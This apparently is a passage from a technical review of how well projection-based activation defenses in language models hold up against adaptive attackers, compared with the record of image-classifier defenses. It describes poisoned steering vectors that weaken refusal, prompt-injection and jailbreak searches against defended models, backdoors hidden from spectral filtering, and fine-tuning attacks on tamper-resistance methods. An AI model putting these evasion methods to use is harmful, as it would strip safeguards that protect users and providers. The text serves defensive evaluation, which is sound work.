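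The replacements turned the vector towards the anti-refusal direction, which is the refusal direction with its sign reversed. Clean vectors were almost perpendicular to this direction, while poisoned ones had average cosines of 0.22 to 0.59 with it. With a poisoned vector, the models answered 20% to 55% of harmful prompts, compared with less than 11% for clean vectors in seven of the eight combinations and 25% in the eighth.

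Projecting the refusal direction out of the poisoned vectors lowered attack success by 27 percentage points on average and closed 82% of the gap to the clean vectors. The advertised attribute appeared about as often as before, and its rate changed by at most nine points in any combination. Projection also made little difference to clean vectors, so a user could apply it to every downloaded vector without knowing which are poisoned.

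The advertised effect survived partly because projection left most of the poisoned vector intact. For lowercase on Llama, the poisoned vector had a cosine of 0.48 with the anti-refusal direction, so projection removed 23% of its squared length and left a vector 88% as long. Most of the harm was in the removed part because the attacker had chosen replacements that increased this cosine.

The defender in this test also removed exactly the direction that the attacker had aimed for. A real defender would have a separate estimate of that direction. By the earlier near-miss calculation, if the two estimates had a cosine of 0.9, about 19% of the push along the attacker's direction would survive. Even with a perfect match, 18% of the gap remained on average, so some of the harm probably came from other directions that the attacker hadn't tried to use.

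### An attacker who keeps the cosine low

A user could also screen vectors and reject any whose cosine with the anti-refusal direction is above a threshold. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about this screen. They took the lowercase vector on Llama, where poisoning had raised attack success the most, and reran the attack with the cosine capped so that the vector would pass. With a cap of 0.10, attack success was 5.7%, compared with 4.3% for the clean vector and 55% for the uncapped attack. The capped attack kept only 3% of the uncapped attack's gain over the clean vector, and no cap from 0.05 to 0.30 let it keep more than 9%.

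The main weakness of this test is that the attacker still optimised for a higher cosine with the known direction, and the cap only limited how high it could go. The search never measured whether the model answered harmful requests, so it couldn't select for replacements that suppressed refusal in some other way. It also stopped early, reaching a cosine of only 0.21 with a cap of 0.30.

The attacker faced the screen, not the projection, but this matters less than it might seem because the capped vectors were already close to projected ones. Projecting out the refusal direction from a vector whose cosine with it is 0.10 removes only 1% of the vector's squared length. The results with the capped vectors show that little harm remains outside the refusal direction when nobody is trying to put it there.

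A stronger test would apply the projection to each candidate vector and then score the vector by how many harmful requests the model answers. The attacker should also be able to retune the steering strength, because the best strength may differ from that of the original attack. The test should cover all eight combinations, since the one most vulnerable to the original attack may not be the most vulnerable to an attack through other directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal directions perpendicular to the difference of means, which is some reason to think such an attack could work.

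It might still fail, because the attacker can't move the vector very far. Aidakhmetov and colleagues prove that poisoning can move it by at most

2Lnρ

where n is the number of replacements allowed in each text, ρ is the largest change that one replacement can make to a token's embedding, and L limits how strongly the activations respond to such changes. They don't measure L, so the bound doesn't give a usable number. The attacker can recommend a higher steering strength, but too much steering makes the model repeat itself. The limit on replacements also exists only to keep the texts plausible, so it doesn't restrict an attacker who publishes a vector without any texts.

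### Images that weaken refusal

Many activation defenses have results only for attacks that ignore the defense. For example, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *AdaSteer* that their steering method stopped 91.86% of attacks from seven existing jailbreak methods on Llama-3.1-8B. A few teams have optimised attacks with the defense switched on.

The defense closest to a plain projection is JRS-Rem, which protects vision-language models. These models accept images as well as text, and adding an image to a harmful request can make them answer something they would otherwise refuse. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, computed a jailbreak direction d as the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful requests it answered and on those it refused. For each new input, the defense runs the model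 with and without the image. If the image changes the last token's activation by Δh, the defense replaces the activation h with

h − (Δh·d)d

whenever the cosine between Δh and d is above 0.2. This returns the component along d to its value for the text alone. It undoes the image's push but keeps whatever the text contributed, so it doesn't protect against jailbreaks that use only text.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, JRS-Rem reduced attack success from 84.9% to 12.4% on a standard set of harmful requests with images. Removing a component of the same size along a random direction left attack success at 84.2%, so the reduction depended on which direction was removed.

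Wei and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew the direction, the threshold and the removal rule. The attacker could replace the top quarter of every image with the same optimised patch. The attacker optimised this patch with the defense on, rewarding it for making the model start its answer by agreeing and penalising it for coming close to the threshold. The attack succeeded on 14%, 6% and 12% of 100 examples under three different penalty weights. A patch optimised without the defense also succeeded on 12% when the defense was turned on.

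This is a better objective than the steering-vector test's, because it rewards compliance directly. But the patch was not a strong attack even on the undefended model, where it succeeded on 79.0% of the examples. The dataset's ordinary images had succeeded on 84.9% of the full set. If optimisation adds nothing when there is no defense, the patch's failure against a defended model is weak evidence that the defense works.

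The penalty may also have weakened the attack. Keeping the cosine below the threshold avoids triggering the defense, but an informed attacker could instead let the defense remove the component along d and rely on other directions. Wei and colleagues don't report a run without the penalty.

### Prompts optimised against AlphaSteer

Sheng and colleagues also ran GCG, the automated prompt search, on Llama-3.1-8B with AlphaSteer switched on. After 200 steps, 4.5% of attacks succeeded. The same search succeeded 20.5% of the time against a fixed refusal vector and 42.5% against the undefended model.

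However, this optimised attack was much less effective than the cipher attack, which needed no optimisation and succeeded 37% of the time. The GCG search was short, running for 200 steps compared with 600 in *Revisiting JBShield*. Sheng and colleagues also don't describe changing the search's objective to favour prompts that receive little steering.

Another of their experiments suggests that an attacker may only need to weaken the steering slightly. FlipAttack disguises a request by flipping its characters or words. Against one version of it, the model refused 84% of requests at the default steering strength of λ = 0.5 but only 18% at 0.45. Since AlphaSteer adds λΔh, a prompt that makes Δh 10% smaller has the same effect as lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.45.

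### Instructions hidden in documents

AI agents that read web pages and emails are exposed to prompt injection. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tests a defense against it with the widest range of adaptive attacks of any activation defense discussed here. The defense computes a direction from the difference between a model's activations when it follows an injected instruction and when it resists one. It then subtracts a fixed amount of that direction from the activation at every token a tool returns, and rescales the activation to its original length. Unlike projection, this doesn't guarantee that the resulting component along the direction is zero.

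On gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, CounterSteer reduced the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 47.5% to 7.9%. Russinovich then gave an attacker the exact vector and strength and used gradients to optimise text through the defended model, which succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. A second attacker rebuilt the vector from the published method, with a cosine similarity of about 0.975 to the original, but none of its 12 attacks succeeded. The close match supports the view that keeping a direction secret offers little protection, although this attacker used the same examples as the defender.

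A much simpler search, which tried 24 wordings of each injection on the defended agent, did better. At least one wording worked for 3 of 18 samples when the goal was to make the agent use a tool of the attacker's choice, and for 13 of 18 when the goal was to change a value in an action the agent was already going to take, such as the address on an email. Without the defense, this second attack worked for all 18. The most successful wordings were bland corrections, while the examples used to compute the direction had mostly differed in how much authority the instruction claimed.

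The defense may have been acting in the wrong place. Linear classifiers could predict whether the model would adopt the attacker's value from its activations while it was writing that value (AUROC 0.82 to 0.90), but not from its activations on the injected text (0.53). Before writing the value, the model had quoted the injected sentence in its own reasoning and then accepted it. Projection applied to the injected text would probably have the same problem, because the classifiers found no direction there to remove. The search still succeeded on 11 of 18 samples when the model was steered while writing, compared with 1 of 18 against SecAlign, a defense that fine-tunes the model.

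Russinovich also used AutoDojo, an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites injections after trying them on the defended agent. After six rounds, it succeeded 17.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 67.3% without the defense. The starting injections already succeeded 14.7% of the time, so the rewriting added little. But six rounds is a small number, and Russinovich did not test a longer attack.

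One experiment measured how far an attacker can move activations using text alone. Because CounterSteer preserves each activation's length, it changes the direction of long activations less than that of short ones. Lengthening the injected instruction's activations by 25%, the smallest increase tested, restored the attacks that change a value. But the best text Russinovich found lengthened them by only about 1%, so the defense held because the attacker's influence on the activations was limited.

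The attack most relevant to projection is text optimised to have only a small component along the chosen direction, and Russinovich lists it as untested. His gradient attacks on the value-changing injections never beat plain injections, but he treats this as a limit of the attacks, not as proof that the defense is robust.

### When another team runs the attack

The JRS-Rem, AlphaSteer and CounterSteer teams each tested their own defense. JBShield's history shows why an attempt by a separate team is valuable. Its developers had also tested their own defense, using an adaptive version of GCG designed to weaken the "toxic" signal and strengthen the "jailbreak" one, and reported that no attacks succeeded on Llama-3-8B.

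In *Revisiting JBShield*, simpler changes to GCG did not consistently get past the defense, but a new objective worked much better. Attack success reached 53.4% against JBShield's detector and 30.7% against the part that edits activations. Recomputing the defense's directions from different numbers of examples did not stop the attack. The early failures could easily have been mistaken for evidence that JBShield was robust, and the adaptive tests on the other defenses may be misleading in the same way.

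Researchers have also evaded other detectors that read a model's activations by optimising attacks against them.

### Training activations to stay the same

Activation consistency training offers a useful comparison because it doesn't remove or add a fixed direction. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, fine-tuned models to process a disguised harmful request as they would process the plain version. The training minimises

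‖h_new(disguised) − h_old(plain)‖²

summed over every layer and over the last few tokens before the model starts to reason. Here, h_old is the activation in the original model and h_new is the activation in the model being trained. If the original model refuses the plain request, the trained model should refuse the disguised one too. The same method can teach a model to ignore injected instructions, by matching its activations to those for the same document without the injection.

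For each defended model, the researchers trained a separate language model to attack it, using reinforcement learning on the scores its attempts received. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which at least one of 40 jailbreak attempts succeeded, and the share of tasks for which at least one of eight prompt injection attempts succeeded.

| Model | Jailbreaks, undefended | Jailbreaks, defended | Injections, undefended | Injections, defended |
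|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 100% | 37% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 96% | 59% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 100% | 63% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 100% | 96% |

The defense worked well against jailbreaks on most of the models but much less well against prompt injection. Testing only with fixed injections would have missed this weakness, because they succeeded only 0.7% of the time on Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark. The trained attacker succeeded at least once on 59% of tasks, partly because it had eight attempts at each. If those attempts were independent, its success rate would be about 11% per attempt, which is still around 15 times the rate for fixed injections.

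The method doesn't start with a fixed direction, but training seems to have produced one in some models. Shah and colleagues computed a vector by averaging the difference between the defended and original models' activations. On the two Qwen models, adding this vector to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the defended model made it comply again. On the other three models, the effect was only partial. Someone with the weights could undo much of the defense on the Qwen models with a single vector. Yet the trained attacker found no prompt that got past the defended Qwen3-8B. This suggests that a defense can depend largely on one direction and still resist an attacker who can only send text.

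However, that attacker was not fully informed, because it learned from the model's answers and their scores without access to activations or gradients. Shah and colleagues warn that an attack with direct access to gradients might succeed. The jailbreak attacker also trained on only 15 harmful requests. Its results are good evidence about a persistent user of a hosted model, but weaker evidence about someone who can optimise prompts on an open copy.

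## What happened to earlier defenses when attackers adapted?

Researchers have tested defenses against informed attackers for much longer in image classification than in language models. Several of the image defenses were projections or closely related methods. Most stopped the attacks that existed at the time, then failed against an attack designed to defeat them.

These attacks use adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label. The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to every pixel, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that favours the wrong label, and repeats this many times. Researchers judge a defense by the size of the change needed to fool the classifier, called the distortion, or by the classifier's accuracy when they limit that size. On CIFAR-10, a set of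 small colour photos in ten classes, a common limit is 0.031 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 out of 256 brightness levels.

### Keeping only the main components

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks perpendicular directions, called components, by how much a dataset varies along them. Natural images vary mostly along the leading components, and some researchers suspected that adversarial changes relied on the minor ones. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) therefore proposed reducing images to their leading components before classifying them. It reported that such defenses halved the success of a range of attacks, including white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model and knows the defense.

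Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a defense that projects images onto a smaller number of components. They used MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained 26 versions of a simple network, each with a different number of components, and attacked every version directly. The most robust version kept 25 components, and fooling it took almost three times as much distortion as fooling the version with all 784. But a standard convolutional network with no defense was both more accurate and harder to fool. They also turned the projected images back into pixels so that a convolutional network could use them, and found that the projection added no robustness.

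This projection removed 759 of the 784 dimensions. If the remaining 25 had been random directions, the result from Fawzi and colleagues described earlier would predict a distortion about 5.6 times as large (√(784/25)). The attacker probably did better than that because the network had learned to recognise digits from those 25 components, which made it sensitive to changes along them.

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel used the same idea to detect attacks, by flagging images with unusually large minor components. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that this worked on MNIST if the attacker ignored the detector. It worked because MNIST digits have a black border, so the minor components consist almost entirely of border pixels, which ordinary attacks brighten slightly. The last 74 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. An attacker who changed only the leading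 components escaped detection, and on CIFAR-10, which has no such border, there was no difference to detect. The direction that separated attacks from normal images came from the dataset and was largely unrelated to what fools a classifier. A harmful direction estimated from one collection of prompts could have the same flaw.

Carlini and Wagner studied ten detection methods. Six were much less effective than their developers believed when tested with a stronger attack than the developers had used, even though the attacker didn't know about the detector. When the attacker targeted the detector, five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

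One of the detectors was a classifier trained to put adversarial examples in a separate class. It caught 98.5% of attacks by people unaware of it. An informed attacker succeeded every time, with only 10% more distortion. Hiding the detector's parameters didn't help much, because an attacker who trained a substitute on separate data still succeeded 98% of the time.

The most effective defense ran the network many times with random neurons switched off and flagged images that got inconsistent labels. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They then changed the attack's objective and succeeded 98% of the time. The defense did force the attack to distort images more. The average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, making it almost noticeable to people, and fivefold on CIFAR-10, where people still could not notice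 it.

### Mapping images back to the data manifold

Natural images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Researchers often picture that part as a curved surface, called the data manifold, and they suspected that adversarial examples lie just off it. If so, a defender could move each image to the nearest point on the surface before classifying it. This is a nonlinear version of the "confine" form of projection.

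PixelDefend used a generative model, a network that has learned what natural images look like, to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. Defense-GAN used a generator, which turns a short list of numbers into an image. For each input, it searched for the list that produced the image closest to the input, then classified that image instead.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at one machine learning conference, all of which claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven of them, including PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, depended on obfuscated gradients. These defenses made the gradient missing, random or useless, so gradient-based attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed.

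The researchers got around PixelDefend by approximating the gradient. PixelDefend changes an image only slightly, so the attacker can run the real defense when classifying the image but compute the gradient as if the defense left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many steps still leads to an adversarial example. For defenses that used random changes, the attacker averaged the gradient over many random draws.

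The table shows accuracy under attack for defenses with a clear starting figure. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to label adversarial examples correctly.

| Defense | Dataset | Developers' attack | Attack designed for the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
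| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 96% | 55%, later 3% |

Athalye and colleagues made two attempts to break Defense-GAN. They first showed that adversarial examples exist on the generator's surface. A perfect projection would leave these images unchanged and so offer no protection, and the images needed only 1.46 times as much distortion as those that fool the undefended classifier. But Defense-GAN's search for z was imperfect, so it moved the images slightly, and many no longer fooled the classifier. They could reduce accuracy only to 55%.

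*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) added a stronger attack in its 2019 revision. The attack treated the projection's errors as random noise and searched the generator's surface for images that the classifier would still mislabel after a small random shift. This reduced accuracy to 3% under the same limit on distortion. The protection that had survived the earlier attack therefore came from errors in the projection, which an attacker could plan for.

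A failed adaptive attack can also make a defense look stronger than it is to the people who run the attack. The developers of one detection method in the 2018 study had tried to evade it by adding its score to their attack's objective, but never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues found that gradient descent was getting stuck. They ignored the detector and looked for images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the images as normal, almost the same share as for unaltered images.

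Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as random search finding adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case and can't show conclusively whether a defense is sound. Researchers again attacked published defenses in 2020, and did the same for language model defenses in 2025.

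A failed gradient attack is more informative against a plain linear projection than it was against PixelDefend, because the projection is a matrix multiplication and an attacker with the weights can compute exact gradients through it. But many practical defenses, such as JRS-Rem, add a threshold. The activation jumps at the threshold, and the gradient on one side does not reflect the jump.

### How many directions fool a classifier

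The attacks on PCA and on data manifolds worked because the defenders had kept directions that the attacker could use. Tramèr and colleagues counted such directions around a single image and checked how many would also fool a second network. About 25 of 44 did for the simple networks, but only about 2 of 15 did for the convolutional networks. An attacker who works on a copy of a model can therefore expect some directions to carry over, but how many depends heavily on the kind of model.

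All 44 directions partly align with the gradient, because the search looked only for directions that do. On one network, Tramèr and colleagues also looked for the best change perpendicular to the gradient, and it didn't fool the network. Removing the gradient direction for that image might therefore have blocked the whole set. But the gradient depends on the image, so a fixed projection can't remove it for every image.

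This method can also miss directions when the gradient is misleading. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* examined one adversarially trained model and found no adversarial directions aligned with the gradient for about 80% of images, but at least 90 such directions for most of the rest. This suggests that training had hidden the gradient for many images without removing the weakness.

In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues attacked image classifiers using the difference of means, the same kind of direction that many projection defenses remove. They took images of 3s and 7s and shifted each one towards the average of the other class, without using any model to compute the direction. This reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier from 98.2% to 39%, of a simple neural network from 99.3% to 43%, and of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%.

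Projecting out the difference of means would still have been a weak defense. In the space where each model makes its final decision, the cosine between the model's weights and the difference of means was between 0.51 and 0.79. The near-miss formula implies that, after the projection, an informed attacker who could push directly in that space would need a push only 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as before. The classifiers use this direction, but they also use others, much as word embeddings keep gender information outside the gender direction.

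### Poisoned data that doesn't stand out

Other defenders tried to find a harmful direction in the training data. An attacker typically plants a backdoor in an image classifier by adding training images that have a wrong label and a small mark that serves as the trigger.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that a network would represent the trigger very strongly because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. They trained a network on the suspect data and collected its internal representation R(x) of each image in a class. They then subtracted the class mean m and found the direction v along which the representations varied most. Each image got the score

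((R(x) − m)·v)²

Tran and colleagues removed the highest-scoring images and trained a new network on the rest. This method deletes examples instead of a component, but like a projection defense, it depends on the harm showing up along a direction the defender can estimate.

They proved that the method works if the squared distance between the mean representations of the clean and poisoned images is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group along any direction. With 5% poisoned images, this requires a distance of at least about 11σ. The proof gives no guarantee for smaller distances.

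In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 74% to almost 100% of test images before the cleaning. Afterwards, it worked at most about one percentage point more often than on a network trained without poisoned data. The attacker knew the network's architecture and training method but did not try to hide the poison from this defense.

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, gave the attacker control of training. They trained the classifier alongside a second network, which was trained to distinguish clean from poisoned images by their representations, and rewarded the classifier for preventing this. After spectral filtering, a standard backdoor worked 1.5% of the time, while a backdoor trained with their method worked 97.3% of the time. Tran and colleagues had assumed a weaker attacker, whose victims train their own models.

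Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that an attacker can do much the same by choosing only the data. Their poisoned images gave the network a weaker and more varied signal during training, so the images' representations mixed with those of clean images. The table compares these attacks with standard versions on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE is a later and stronger defense of the same type. Attack success is the share of triggered images that a network misclassified after training on the cleaned data.

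| Poisoning attack | Poison removed by spectral signatures | Attack success afterwards | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, standard | 98.0% | 1.3% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Patch, adaptive | 10.0% | 93.1% | 0% | 94.8% |
| Blended image, standard | 53.8% | 58.6% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Blended image, adaptive | 13.3% | 62.0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison in each of the six standard attacks that Qi and colleagues tried, so it would have looked almost perfect in a test that used only standard attacks.

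The disguise made the attack less effective. Without any defense, the adaptive blended attack worked 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the standard one. The attacker also had to limit the amount of poison, because with 1,000 poisoned images the trigger's signal became strong enough to detect again. When Qi and colleagues used the true labels to find the best boundary between clean and poisoned images, they still saw a difference between the groups, but a defender without those labels had no reliable way to find the direction that separated them.

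Spectral signatures also missed some attacks that were not designed to evade them. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the trigger never appears in the training images. Of the 800 images in a class, 100 were poisoned. The filter flagged 135 images, but in most tests none of those were poisoned. Flagging 135 at random would have caught about 17 poisoned images. Spectral signatures are still used, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models trained on program code.

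### What lasted

Only two of the nine defenses in the 2018 study withstood the new attacks, and both used adversarial training. The better one classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when attacks stayed within the usual limit on distortion, while the accuracy of ordinary networks fell to zero. Adding thermometer encoding to that defense lowered its accuracy to 30%, and adding PixelDefend made no difference.

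At every step, adversarial training searches for the change that currently does the most damage and teaches the network to resist it, so the defender doesn't have to identify a harmful direction. The protection therefore depends on how good the search is. The version with thermometer encoding did worse because its developers had trained it against a weaker attack. Similarly, the protection from Yu and colleagues' refusal-feature training depends on how well it simulates refusal removal.

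The best of these networks still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. The training covers changes up to a chosen size, measured in a chosen way, and Athalye and colleagues note that it gives only limited protection when the attacker measures size differently. They also say it is difficult to apply to ImageNet, a much larger set of photos.

Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee. It classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, then no change shorter than

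s × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice, the defender estimates p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the limit is about 1.16. If an attacker spread a change of that length evenly over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, each would move by about 0.02, or five brightness levels. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, and it says only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct.

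Smoothing's guarantee covers changes in any direction up to a certain length, while projection's covers changes of any length but only along the directions it removes.

### Does the comparison with language models hold?

Attacks are harder to find for prompts than for images. An image attacker can change each pixel by a tiny amount and follow an exact gradient. A prompt consists of separate tokens, and the gradient may point to an embedding that belongs to no token, so methods such as GCG have to test candidate replacements. The failures of image defenses therefore probably overstate how easily a prompt can get around a projection.

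The difficulty of searching for prompts makes a failed prompt attack weaker evidence that a defense works. The gradient attacks on PixelDefend failed because the search was hard, and the GCG search against AlphaSteer may have failed for the same reason. Prompt attackers also don't have to stay close to an original input, as image attackers do, so they can rewrite the whole request as a cipher or a story.

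Someone who publishes a steering vector without the texts behind it is in much the same position as an image attacker, because they can adjust continuous numbers and compute exact gradients through the defender's projection. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, so the record of image defenses is a good reason to be cautious about their favourable result.

The backdoor attacks are the closest comparison for fine-tuning. Someone who trains and publishes a LoRA adapter controls training, like Tan and Shokri's attacker, while a customer who uploads a dataset controls only the data, like the attacker in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments make it more plausible that a customer could choose data to spread harm over many directions. They should lower confidence most in defenses that compute their directions from the customer's own update, such as the rank-two projection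 that Lee and colleagues tested. GuardSpace estimates its subspace from the provider's prompts, so poisoned data can't shift it.

Projection has one advantage in language models that it lacks in image classifiers. An image classifier has to distinguish a 3 from a 7, so the defender can't delete the directions that separate them, which are the ones an attacker uses. A language model doesn't need a cruel persona to be useful. If a harmful behaviour occupies directions that ordinary tasks don't use, the defender can remove all of them with little effect on the model's usefulness.

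Dimension reduction has also looked better on image tasks that need less information. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) argues that dimension reduction harms ordinary classifiers but suits a system that only needs to recognise one class and reject everything else. The paper's defense held up in its developers' own white-box tests. *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022) found that applying PCA before training weakened poisoning attacks on a classifier that labels each image by its most similar training example. Reducing MNIST to 32 or 128 dimensions did this with little loss of accuracy, but the classifier lost more accuracy on a second dataset.

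The size of this advantage depends on how separate the harmful directions are from the useful ones. The separation looks fairly good for refusal but poor for the alignment directions that Ponkshe and colleagues tested. A provider who projects those out is closer to the image defenders, who couldn't block the attacker without damaging the classifier.

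## How should a projection defense be tested?

A test that uses an adaptive attack can still miss an attack that would break the defense. In the steering-vector experiment with a capped cosine, the attacker never checked whether the model complied, and the image patch used against JRS-Rem was weak even with the defense switched off. Image-classifier researchers made many similar mistakes and wrote advice on how to avoid them. Most of that advice also applies to projection defenses, though they need a few additional checks.

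### Threat models and sanity checks

A defender should first state a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, the defender's claim is either impossible to refute by experiment or trivial to refute. For example, an attacker who is allowed to rewrite the weights can always undo a projection.

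The attacker should also know how the defense works. Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to rely on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A cryptographic key meets both conditions. A harmful direction can't be replaced this way, because a defender who switches to a new direction leaves the old one unprotected. If the weights are public, attackers can also extract the direction.

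Testing on random inputs can't replace an attack, because it can miss rare failures that an attacker can search for directly. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

A failed attack may just mean that the tester ran it badly. Carlini and colleagues therefore list checks on the attack itself, including these:

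| What the tester should see | Likely problem otherwise |
|---|---|
| Success rises to 100% as the limits on the attacker loosen | The search is broken |
| Many small steps work better than one large step | The gradient is misleading |
| Doubling the number of steps adds no further success | The attack stopped too early |
| The attack beats random changes of the same size | The search finds nothing useful |
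| The attack works on the same model without the defense | The attack is too weak to test anything |
| The adaptive attack beats every standard attack | The adaptation made the attack worse |

The GCG attack on AlphaSteer fails the last check because a cipher that needed no optimisation worked much better. Carlini and colleagues warn that a worthless defense could still pass every check on their list.

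They also recommend counting success separately for each input. If one attack works on half of the harmful requests and a second works on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every request.

### Why 13 adaptive tests failed

By 2020, nearly all new image defenses came with an adaptive test, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected 13 defenses from leading conferences and got around all of them. The developers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the developers of the other didn't reply.

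The successful attacks needed no new techniques. They were simpler than the ones in the original papers and stayed as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen objective. Many developers had tested their defenses with attacks that broke earlier ones, without adapting those attacks to the new defense.

The developers had often chosen that objective poorly. In their 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if a higher score always means a stronger attack. Several developers had used inconsistent objectives, so even a perfect optimiser could have reached the best score without fooling the classifier. Extra penalty terms can cause similar problems, and Tramèr and colleagues advise leaving them out unless the attack needs them. The JRS-Rem attack had such a term, which kept the cosine below the defense's threshold.

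*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that partly automates adaptive attacks by assembling them from the components of known ones. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier concluded that nobody can automate such attacks. On 10 of 24 defenses, the tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than the best standard tool, and it did about as well on the rest. A tool like this is a good minimum test, but it may miss a weakness that calls for a new idea.

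Attacks can also look stronger than they are. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a bug that let an attack, after k stages, change an image by up to k times the allowed amount.

### How a small change reverses a result

Fine-tuning attacks have many settings, and a defense may survive only some of them, as two defenses for open-weight models illustrate. RepNoise, from *Representation Noising* (2024), pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. Both face the same kind of attack as most projection defenses, though neither is a projection defense itself.

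Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested RepNoise and TAR within the limits their developers had set. They first changed only the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples. With five seeds, the most successful attacks on RepNoise at two learning rates left the model about as harmful as an undefended one. TAR was meant to keep a model's accuracy at chance (25%) on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. Its developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. In the retest, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before the defense.

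Other small changes also made the attacks more reliable. The attacker could replace the developers' training code with a widely used standard version, or raise the learning rate more gradually at the start and lower it towards the end. Qi and colleagues found that TAR caused enormous gradients in the first few steps, which damaged the model before it could relearn anything, and that a gentler start avoided this. The defense had blocked a particular way of starting the training, but the biological knowledge was still recoverable.

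With the first version of TAR, the attacker didn't need to train the model. Putting the questions in the model's usual chat format, and reading its whole answer instead of comparing the probabilities of four letters, raised accuracy from about 25% to more than 45%. TAR's developers had by then found biology text in the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities. They removed it and released a second version, which did not have this weakness but often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. Its accuracy on school arithmetic was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original model.

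RepNoise's own developers had noticed that it was sensitive to the random seed. With one seed it survived three epochs of an attack, and with another it failed after one epoch at the same learning rate. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared RepNoise with a new method using three seeds. RepNoise did better on the first seed and much worse on the other two, with harmful scores of 15.74, 44.35 and 36.91, compared with 27.47, 24.61 and 24.57 for the new method.

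An attacker who trains an adapter can run several seeds and publish the most harmful result, so a test should report the worst run as well as the average. The attacker can also stop training whenever the model is most harmful, so the test should measure harm throughout training, as the testing framework *TamperTest* does.

Tests may also leave out a whole class of attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tested the defenses TAR and SEAM. SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities, but refusal removal, which needs no fine-tuning, raised attack success against it from 2% to 73% on one set of requests. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard for open-weight models, because users can manipulate prompts or activations with far fewer resources.

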